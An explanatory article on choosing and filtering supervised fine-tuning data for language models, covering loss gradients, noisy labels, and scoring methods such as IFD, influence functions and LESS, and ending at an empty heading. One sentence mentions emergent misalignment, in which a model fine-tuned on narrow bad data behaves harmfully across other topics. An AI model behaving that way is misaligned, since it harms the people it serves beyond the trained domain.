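# Which fine-tuning examples help or harm a language model: data selection and noise in supervised fine-tuning

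## What does a model learn from one fine-tuning example?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a pretrained language model on pairs of prompts and responses, which makes the model more likely to produce those responses. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and to correct an assistant that misbehaves. The examples may come from human writers, older datasets or another model, and often nobody has checked most of them. Developers therefore have to decide whether to train on all the available examples (the pool) or only a selection. To choose sensibly, they first need to know what one example does to a model, which they can work out for a single training step with fairly simple calculus.

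A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

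### The loss and its gradient

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the data. For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises a loss, which Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define as a sum with one term for each response token:

$$L = -\ln p(y_1 \mid x) - \ln p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \ln p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

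Each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to one response token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. The target at each position is the token in the example, whether or not the example is factually correct. The term for that token is small if the model already gave it a high probability.

The training loss usually sums over only the response tokens. The machine-learning author Raschka gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. If the loss included the prompt, about 95% of its terms would train the model to reproduce the user's text. "Masking" the prompt leaves those terms out of the loss, but the model still receives the prompt as input and learns how the response depends on it.

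To get its probabilities, the model first computes a raw score for each token $v$, the logit $z_v$, and then converts the scores with the softmax function, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating the loss at one position with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y]$$

where the last term is one for the target token and zero for all others. For the target, then, the gradient is $p - 1$. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the target's logit with a force of $1 - p$ and pushes every other logit down in proportion to the probability that token currently has.

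Suppose the response is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9. The loss at that token is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, and the gradient on its logit has size 0.1. If an annotator had mistakenly written "Lyon", to which the model gives 0.01, the loss would be 4.6 and the gradient on the "Lyon" logit would have size 0.99, about ten times larger. Training on "Lyon" would also lower the logit for "Paris", with a gradient of size 0.9. Now suppose another example correctly names the birthplace of an obscure poet, and the model gives that town 0.01 as well. The loss and the gradient on the town's logit are the same as for "Lyon", because both depend only on the probability the model gives the target, not on whether the target is true.

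A very improbable target token can raise the average loss a great deal, but the gradient on its own logit is barely larger than for a moderately surprising token. For example, a target with probability 0.0001 has twice the loss of one with probability 0.01, but the gradient's magnitude rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999.

The same formula shows what happens when examples disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives the general version, in which the gradient on each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. Suppose ten examples share a prompt, and nine answer "Paris" and one answers "Lyon". The gradients cancel when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, because each "Paris" example then contributes −0.1 to the gradient on the "Paris" logit and the "Lyon" example contributes 0.9. Trained for long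 enough on this prompt alone, the model would reproduce the annotators' error rate. Real datasets rarely repeat a prompt ten times, so much depends on how training on one prompt carries over to others.

Training changes the logits only by changing the weights. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if small changes to the weights can move the logits in any direction, the size of the weight gradient is at least $\gamma(1 - p)$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. This lower bound guarantees a sizeable gradient for surprising tokens but does not rule out a large one for familiar tokens. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives similar bounds for reinforcement learning and argues that improbable tokens tend to dominate an update averaged over many tokens.

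Whether this is a fault is debatable. Liu and colleagues think it often is, since a reference response is only one of many good ones and the loss lowers the probability of a valid paraphrase just as it would nonsense, so they drop improbable tokens from the loss. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) takes a similar approach to positions where the model is undecided. The obvious drawback is that a model has little left to learn from tokens it already predicts well.

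### How one example changes other answers

Nobody fine-tunes a model on the capital of France in order to hear about the capital of France. The hope is that the update carries over. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, works out how far it does. After one small step on an example $(x_u, y_u)$, the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other input $x_o$ is approximately

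$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x_o)\, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\, \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap computed above, prediction minus target. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two inputs are to the model. It multiplies the gradients of their logits with respect to the weights, and is large when the same weights strongly affect the logits of both inputs. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts the result so that probabilities still sum to one. The approximation ignores terms of order $\eta^2$, which is reasonable for one step but less reliable over thousands.

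Ren illustrates this with handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also makes the model more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike, but barely changes how it reads a 0. For language models, the similarity is between whole prompt-and-response sequences. Training on one response raises the probability of similar responses, such as rephrasings, but the trained response's own rise in probability also lowers that of all the alternatives. Early in training, the first effect can be stronger for rephrasings. As the gap between the model's predictions and the trained response closes, that effect weakens, and the probability of the rephrasings may start to fall.

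Similarity here is based on gradients and may not match what a person would call relevant. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) hypothesize that this may explain some of the fabrication seen after fine-tuning, when a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another. If so, training on a correct example can also make the model answer a different question incorrectly.

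### Batches, epochs, LoRA and preference pairs

In practice, a training run computes the average gradient over a small group of examples, called a batch, and then changes the weights once, which counts as one update. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Kopiczko and colleagues call the total number of updates in a run the update budget, which at batch size one equals the number of examples multiplied by the number of epochs. Larger batches mean fewer updates. One epoch on 5,000 examples takes 625 updates at batch size 8 and 79 at batch size 64. In a second epoch, the examples change the weights less than fresh data would, because the first pass has already raised the targets' probabilities.

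Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people who compare datasets use *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which needs less. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, so the layer uses $W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the change. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training starts from exactly the original model.

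LoRA changes which weights training can update, and therefore the similarity term that determines which other answers become more or less likely, but it does not change the gradient on the logits. Full fine-tuning fits the data slightly better. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that LoRA achieves a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on held-out examples. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports larger gaps in code and mathematics.

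SFT can only show a model what to write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on pairs of a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Its gradient raises the probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one. DPO measures both probabilities relative to a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and a setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. Each pair's weight in the gradient starts at one half, grows if the model comes to rank the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks as the model gets the order right. Lowering the probability of responses can cause problems of its own. Ren and Sutherland analyse why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely.

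### Ways an example can be bad

"Bad data" can mean several things, and they affect the loss differently. The simplest case is a wrong label, which is a false target such as "Lyon" above. Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the training data, at some stated rate.

Errors in reasoning are harder to locate. Many datasets include a reasoning trace, the written intermediate steps before a final answer, and annotators usually judge the trace by that answer. If a 2,000-token response ends in a wrong five-token answer, the annotator has checked only 0.25% of the tokens in the loss. The other 1,995 tokens may be correct, or an early error may have made everything after it wrong. A trace with bad steps can also reach the right answer and pass the check.

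Sometimes the prompt is damaged but the response is fine. For example, a question may refer to a table that was lost in processing, while the response quotes figures from it. The loss is computed only on the response tokens, so the damaged prompt affects training only as context for the response. The model learns to produce confident figures from a prompt that doesn't contain them.

A redundant example has no flaw of its own, but the pool contains many others like it. At first, the gradients from these similar examples add up and push the model towards whatever the examples have in common. Once the model has fitted a few of them, the rest have small gradients and mostly use up updates.

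Some correct examples may still do harm. An example that states a fact the model doesn't know has the same large gradient as a falsehood, and it may teach the model to assert things it has no basis for. A correct example can also have poor response fit, meaning that the response is improbable under the model being trained, even though the model could have answered correctly in other words. For instance, a mathematician's terse proof may fit poorly if the model writes long, chatty ones. Much of the gradient then goes toward changing the model's style.

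Instructions for making a poison may be accurate, fluent and easy to learn, but they are still harmful examples because we don't want a model to give them. Such data can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain behaves harmfully across many other topics.

These categories overlap, and several of them depend on the model as much as on the text. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a high-quality example as one that improves the target objective from the model's current state. An example that is redundant for a large model may be new to a small one. Surprise alone is also a poor guide to quality, because a method that scores examples by loss or gradient size will give the mislabelled capital and the poet's birthplace similar scores.

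### Three comparisons that people confuse

In Xu and colleagues' terms, selection gives equal weight to the examples it keeps and zero to the rest. Filtering is selection that removes examples judged bad and keeps everything else. Claims that selection "works" can rest on different comparisons. For example, a method might pick 5,000 examples from a pool of 50,000, with training at batch size one.

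| Training set | Examples | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Selected subset | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Random subset | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Selected subset, repeated | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Random subset, repeated | 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 |

Comparing a model trained on the selected subset with one trained on the full pool tests whether the other 45,000 examples are needed. But if both train for one epoch, the model trained on the full pool also gets ten times as many updates. Those extra updates could improve the model or disturb it more, so either result may be due to the length of training rather than the choice of examples.

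Comparing the selected subset with a random subset of the same size, called the random baseline, tests the selection method itself. Without that comparison, a result such as "10% of the data matches all of it" is not evidence for the method, because if the pool is redundant enough, almost any 10% would match the full pool.

The third comparison uses the same number of updates for both datasets, so the model trains on the subset ten times and on the full pool once. This repetition has its own effects, so only a comparison with a random subset, also repeated ten times, can show whether a gain came from the choice of examples or from training on fewer examples more often.

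Two runs with the same number of updates can still train on different amounts of text. If the selected responses average 600 tokens and the random ones 200, the selected run trains on three times as much text. Xu and colleagues count the budget in tokens in their formal treatment, and advise keeping the pool, the training budget and the evaluation fixed when comparing methods.

### The same choice in repairing one behaviour

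Behavioural repair is fine-tuning meant to correct one unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The pool is a set of corrected responses, perhaps only a few hundred, and one can train on all of it or on a part. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, observe that using every repair example is common, and that it may add noise or dilute the signal specific to the behaviour. They look for a subset that scores within a margin $\epsilon$ of the full repair set on held-out tests of the behaviour. Those tests cover only the behaviour under repair, so damage elsewhere has to be measured separately. A subset could meet the condition and still make the model worse at arithmetic, for example. The risk is real because a corrected response is, almost by definition, one the model currently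 finds improbable. The tokens that differ from what the model would usually write produce updates at nearly full strength, and the similarity term carries part of each update over to prompts that needed no repair.

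## How are fine-tuning examples scored and selected?

A pool of fine-tuning examples has far too many possible subsets to train a model on each one and keep the best. The number of ways to choose 5,000 examples from 50,000 has about 7,000 digits. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, which is to score each example for its likely usefulness and take the top scorers until the budget runs out. This ignores redundancy, since two copies of an excellent example get the same high score, so many methods also have a rule for making the selection more diverse.

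Some methods need target examples, which are a few examples of the task or behaviour the developer cares about. Others use only the pool of candidate examples and look for ones that are accurate, difficult or representative. Princeton University's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models* calls choosing a subset that represents the whole pool "coreset selection" and choosing the examples closest to a target "transfer selection". A developer who wants better answers to questions in Bengali can write a few such questions and answers as target examples, but someone building a general assistant may have no particular target.

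### Ratings from a judge model

The most obvious way to find out whether an example is any good is to ask. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT about each of the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, a dataset whose responses came from an older OpenAI model. Their prompt contains the instruction, any accompanying input and the response, and requests an accuracy score from 0 to 5 followed by an explanation. If $G(x)$ is the score of example $x$ and $\tau$ is a threshold, the selected set is

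$$S = \{x : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ at 4.5 after looking at a histogram of the scores, which left 9,229 examples, about 18% of the Alpaca pool. A threshold of 4.0 left about 39,000. Raising the threshold from 4.0 to 4.5 therefore removes more than half of the pool.

A judge model can check an answer against facts it has learned, while the other scores below come from the probabilities, gradients or internal states of a model run on the example. The judge therefore has a chance of rejecting "Lyon" as the capital of France while accepting the correct birthplace of an obscure poet, but only if it has learned both facts. Chen and colleagues point out that strong models write eloquent mistakes that people struggle to spot, and a judge model may miss them too. The rating also doesn't depend on the model being trained, so a correct answer gets the top rating even if that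 model would already have given it.

### Perplexity and other difficulty scores

A second family of methods looks for examples that the model finds hard. The simplest measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per response token. For a response of $T$ tokens with a total loss of $L$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L/T}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. An average loss of 1.2 gives a perplexity of about 3.3, as if the model were choosing evenly among 3.3 tokens at each step, and perfect prediction gives 1. Top-PPL selection keeps the examples with the highest perplexity, on the theory that the model has the most to learn from them. Mid-PPL selection keeps those in the middle of the range, which leaves out both what the model already knows and much of the garbled text. The basic version of either method needs no target examples, but Yin and Rush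 first fine-tune the scoring model on some so that perplexity depends on the task.

GraNd, which Li and Wang include in their comparison, ranks examples by gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert_2$, and keeps those with the largest values. This is the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. It estimates how much an example would change the model's weights but ignores the direction of the change.

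Difficulty can also be measured over the course of training. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, adapt several such scores from work on classifiers. For each epoch, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the response tokens. The average of these values across epochs is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. An example with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24, while one that stays at 0.5 has the same confidence and no variability. Examples with low confidence or high variability count as difficult. A related score, the variance of gradients, measures how much an example's gradients fluctuate during training. All these scores require training on the whole pool, so they save computation only if the selected subset is used repeatedly.

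### Instruction-following difficulty

Some answers are improbable whatever the question. A response full of rare chemical names will have a high loss after almost any prompt. To correct for this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which divides the answer's average loss given the question by its average loss alone:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

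Suppose an answer has a loss of 2.0 on its own. If adding the question lowers the loss to 1.2, the IFD is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6. If adding it lowers the loss only to 1.9, the IFD is 0.95. Li and colleagues interpret the higher score as a sign that the model has trouble following the instruction and so has more to learn from the example.

Li and colleagues first train the base model briefly on instructions. They sort the pool's instructions into 100 clusters, take ten examples from each and train on those 1,000 for one epoch. They then use the resulting model to compute the loss on every answer in the pool with and without its question. The ratio of the first loss to the second is the example's IFD. They discard examples with an IFD above 1, where the question makes the answer less likely and the two probably don't belong together, and select the remaining examples with the highest scores.

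However, a question can fail to help for more than one reason. For example, a processing error might attach an explanation of photosynthesis to a question about French history. The question contains nothing about photosynthesis, but it makes a tidy explanation in English more likely, which might lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.9. The IFD would then be 0.95, the same as for the supposedly instructive example above, so the cut-off at 1 wouldn't remove the mismatched pair.

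Wrong answers on the right topic can also get a high IFD. Suppose the model gives the one-word answer "Paris" a probability of 0.0001 without the question and 0.9 after "What is the capital of France?" Its IFD is the ratio of the two losses, 0.105/9.2, or about 0.01. If the probability of "Lyon" rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, its IFD is 4.6/11.5, or 0.4. Among short factual questions like this one, selecting for high IFD would pick the annotators' mistakes.

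Papers disagree on what a high IFD score means. *From Quantity to Quality* treats it as a sign of useful difficulty, while *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats it as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the hardware-description language Verilog, uses IFD to filter out mismatched pairs and keeps all pairs that score below 1 for its next stage.

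Two formulas also share the same name. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) divide perplexities instead of losses, which changes the two scores in the worked example to 0.45 and 0.90. Both formulas cross 1 at the same point, but they can rank examples differently because a ratio of perplexities depends on the difference between the losses rather than their ratio. For instance, an answer whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.5 by the loss formula and looks easier than the example that scores 0.6. By the perplexity formula, it scores 0.82 and looks much harder than that same example, which scores 0.45.

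All these methods keep or drop whole examples. *Forgetting* (2025) argues for selecting tokens instead, because dropping a noisy response also discards its useful parts. *T-SHIRT* (2025) still selects whole examples but computes IFD from only some of their tokens, and it gives an example that scores high on ordinary IFD but low on this version. Selecting tokens makes sense for a long solution with one bad line, if the scores distinguish that line from the rest.

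### Influence functions

A developer who has target examples can try to estimate whether training on a given example would improve performance on the target. This is a use of training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a given behaviour. An influence score is an attribution estimate computed from gradients.

The classic version goes back to statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to modern machine learning. They start with a model whose weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss on $n$ training examples, and give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the old minimum the average gradient was zero, so the extra weight leaves a gradient of $\epsilon \nabla L(z)$. The weights have to move until the total is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature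 of the loss, given by its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a target example $z'$ gives the effect on that target:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the target loss, so the example helps. Removing $z$ is equivalent to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$.

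The formula can be checked on a model that is a single number $\theta$, fitted to ten data points with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean of the points, say 5, and $H$ is 1. If one of the points is 14, the formula predicts, without retraining, that removing it will change $\theta$ by $(5-14)/10 = -0.9$. The true change is −1, because the other nine points average 4.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. One example can move the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but much less where it curves steeply, because there the change would raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang also note that examples with a high loss get more influence, so outliers can dominate. Unlike the difficulty scores, influence has a sign, so an outlier that pushes the model away from the target is scored as harmful.

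For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by repeatedly multiplying it by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient, but a large model may need thousands of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses a compact approximation of $H$ called EK-FAC, which makes the method workable for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Newer work, such as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), replaces $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ approximates the Hessian, and the damping term $\lambda I$ prevents enormous steps in nearly flat directions.

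The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither holds for a language model. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining neural networks. They interpret the scores as estimates of how the model responds near its current weights, and expect them to miss large reorganisations inside the model.

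### LESS and gradient similarity

To select data one needs only a reasonable ranking, so a cruder estimate may do. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, drop the inverse Hessian and consider a single training step, much as Ren's analysis does. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the loss on target $z'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell(z') \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

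An example helps if its gradient points the same way as the target's. The dot product of the two gradients measures this alignment, but it also grows with their lengths. Xia and colleagues average the loss over response tokens and find that short responses tend to have longer gradients, so the dot product favors them. Suppose a short response has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with a target gradient of length 1, while a long response has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. The dot products are 3 and 1.8, so the short response scores higher even though its gradient is less aligned with the target's. Ranking by gradient norm has the same bias. LESS therefore uses the cosine, which ignores length. As a result, an example the model has nearly mastered, whose gradient is tiny, can score as high as one it could still learn a lot from.

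In the first of the full method's four stages, Xia and colleagues train a LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. They need this warm-up because an example's influence late in training depends on which other examples the model has already trained on, and they have not selected those examples yet.

Next, they compute a gradient for every example in the pool at each checkpoint and convert it into the step that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would take. Adam adjusts each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. LoRA has already cut the gradient to under 2% of the model's size, and a random projection shrinks it further to 8,192 numbers. Such projections roughly preserve dot products, so the short vectors can replace the long ones.

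In the third stage, the target examples get the same treatment without the Adam adjustment. Xia and colleagues average the gradients within each group of targets $V_j$, such as the questions in one language, and compute

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z, V_j) = \sum_{i} \bar\eta_i \cos\left(\nabla \ell(V_j; \theta_i),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$, $\bar\eta_i$ is that epoch's average learning rate and $\Gamma$ is the Adam step. An example's final score is its maximum over the groups, so it needs to help with only one of them. The last stage trains on the top 5%, and the model in this stage may be different from the one that did the scoring.

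The dot product in the one-step formula is symmetric, so a small step on $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ by as much as a small step on $z'$ changes the loss on $z$. This helps explain why a method that needs less computation might work. *Train on Validation (ToV)*, by Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, fine-tunes on the target examples and selects the pool examples whose predictions change most. It runs the pool through the model once before and once after this fine-tuning, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each pool example.

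A more direct approach is to train on some of the candidates and test the result. *HARP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pool into groups of similar examples, fine-tunes on a few representative groups and records how much each one raises or lowers accuracy on validation questions. It estimates the effect of untested groups from similar ones, and pulls the estimate towards the overall average when there's little evidence. One version counts only the largest gain in each subject area, in case several groups teach the same thing, and another adds the gains up. HARP measures accuracy directly, whereas LESS estimates a change in loss, but HARP can't separate good examples from bad ones in the same group.

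### Similarity to the target examples

One can also select examples that resemble the target, without estimating what training on them would do. Comparing words takes the least computation. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, does this using word frequencies and needs no neural network. Embedding methods turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors by cosine similarity.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, take their vectors from the model they plan to train, in a method called RDS+. For each token, the last layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, $h_i$. RDS+ averages them over the prompt and response, with more weight on later tokens:

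$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

With four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because each hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so early hidden states contain little of the example. The score for a pool example and a target example is the cosine similarity between their vectors.

Each pool example now has one score per target, and Ivison and colleagues use these scores to select examples round-robin. They take the pool example most similar to the first target, then the remaining example most similar to the second, and so on, cycling through the targets until the set is full. Suppose they are selecting two examples for two targets, and example A scores 0.9 and 0.2 on those targets, B scores 0.8 and 0.3, and C scores 0.3 and 0.5. Round-robin selects A and C, whereas averaging the scores would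 select A and B, which both suit the first target.

A few target examples can strongly influence which training examples are selected. Ivison and colleagues use between 8 and 500 target examples per task. With 8 targets for grade-school mathematics and 10,000 training examples to select, each target determines 1,250 of the selections. To build one dataset for several tasks, they take each training example's highest score within each task, then select the top remaining example for each task in turn. Mathematics scores were consistently higher than those for open-ended chat, so a plain average would have filled the dataset with mathematics.

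Similar texts may still teach a model different things. In an example from Princeton University, the target task is to answer a question in Bengali from a passage. BM25 and an earlier hidden-state method retrieve Bengali texts for other tasks, while LESS retrieves question answering in English. Similarity is also a weak guide to correctness, since a wrong solution to an algebra problem shares nearly all its words with a right one and will probably have a similar vector.

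### Choosing for coverage

Coverage is how well a subset represents the range of inputs in the pool. Methods that select for coverage need no target examples, and they score each example partly by which other examples are in the subset.

K-Center greedy, as Li and Wang describe it, starts from a random example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. If the examples were points on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and it started from 2, it would pick 20 and then 4. This spreads the choices out quickly, but if the point at 20 were a corrupted record, it would still be the second example chosen.

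Pandia and colleagues use clusters instead. They represent each example by the model's last hidden state and run k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, with as many clusters as they want examples. Then they draw one example at random from each cluster. To measure coverage, they compare the share of the pool in each cluster, $P$, with the share of the subset, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

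$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$ is the sum of $P \ln(P/M)$ over the clusters. Suppose the pool is split evenly between two clusters. The divergence is zero if the subset is also split evenly, and 0.22 if the whole subset comes from one cluster. The selection rule doesn't quite match this measure. It takes one example from a crowded cluster and one from a sparse cluster, but the divergence is lowest when the subset keeps the pool's proportions.

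Stratified sampling selects examples across the range of difficulty. CCS, a method also included in Li and Wang's comparison, scores every example by a measure such as loss, divides the range of scores into intervals of equal width and draws the same number of examples from each. Suppose 900 examples have a loss between 0 and 1, 90 between 1 and 2, and 10 between 2 and 3. Drawing ten from each interval selects all of the hardest examples and about 1% of the easiest. This keeps the subset from consisting entirely of hard examples, but it still over-represents the high-loss range, where errors tend to be concentrated.

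Li and Wang's method, SAPS, groups the examples into clusters and favours those far from the cluster centres. They hypothesise that these borderline examples are especially valuable for correcting a behaviour. K-Center also favours unusual examples, whereas drawing at random from each cluster mostly returns typical ones.

### What scoring costs

Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with $N$ weights needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and $6N$ to train on it. Their largest pool has 5,817,792 examples. Assume that every example is $L$ tokens long, that one model does both the scoring and the training, and that training lasts two epochs:

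- scoring the pool once takes $2NL \times 5{,}817{,}792 \approx 11.6$ million $NL$;
- training on 10,000 selected examples takes $2 \times 6NL \times 10{,}000 = 120{,}000\,NL$;
- training on the whole pool takes $2 \times 6NL \times 5{,}817{,}792 \approx 69.8$ million $NL$.

Scoring therefore takes about 97 times as much compute as training on the selected examples, and one sixth as much as training on the whole pool. (Ivison and colleagues' formulas count the scoring pass twice, which would double both figures.) Scoring the pool and training on the selection together take about 17% as much compute as training on the whole pool. But a random 10,000 examples would need no scoring, and the compute used for scoring could instead be used to train on another 970,000 random examples.

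The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the methods:

| Method | Target examples? | Passes over the pool | Cost relative to two epochs on 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | One forward | 97 |
| IFD | No | Two forward, one without the question | Up to 194 |
| Gradient norm | No | One gradient | 291 |
| Clustering on hidden states | No | One forward | 97, plus clustering |
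| RDS+ | Yes | One forward | 97 |
| LESS, three checkpoints | Yes | Three gradient | 873 |

LESS with three checkpoints takes 1.5 times as much compute as training on the entire pool for two epochs. The price of a judge's ratings depends on the judge. Actual running times can differ from these estimates. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 GPU-hours to compute RDS+ vectors for a pool of 4.8 million examples, and about half an hour on one GPU to train on 10,000 examples.

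Yin and Rush argue that the compute budget should include the compute used to score examples. If training lasts only one epoch, computing a gradient for every example in the pool takes as much compute as training on the whole pool, so gradient methods can be worthwhile only when a smaller model does the scoring. From their experiments, they estimate that the model being trained must be about 5 times the size of the scoring model for perplexity scoring to justify the compute it uses, and about 10 times for gradient scoring.

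*Superfiltering* computes IFD with a much smaller model, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), to select data for models of 7 and 13 billion. At that size, one pass over the 5.8 million examples would take less than twice as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen 10,000. On three datasets, GPT-2's IFD rankings correlated at 0.68 to 0.80 with those of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the two models' top 5% had only 24% to 42% of their examples in common.

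Reusing earlier results also reduces computation. LESS stores its projected gradients and RDS+ can store its vectors, so a developer with a new set of target examples only has to process those examples and compare them with the stored gradients or vectors.

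## Does a selected subset beat a random one, or all the data?

The belief that a few good examples are enough for fine-tuning took hold in 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of OpenAI's older DaVinci003 in 65%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

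LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which is the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) started from 175 human-written examples and used an OpenAI model to generate the rest for under $500. The comparison therefore shows that 1,000 careful answers, mostly written by people, beat 52,000 machine-generated ones. LIMA's examples are not a subset of Alpaca's, so the comparison doesn't show whether the owner of a dataset should discard most of it, although people often cite it as proof that less data can beat more.

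A smaller experiment in the same paper tests selection more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters, and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated the first model's responses half a point higher on a six-point scale. However, the filters removed short answers and first-person ones, so they selected for an assistant-like style as well as quality. The paper's main test was also not very independent of the training data. Colleagues of the people who wrote the training prompts wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in contact.

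### Tests against random subsets

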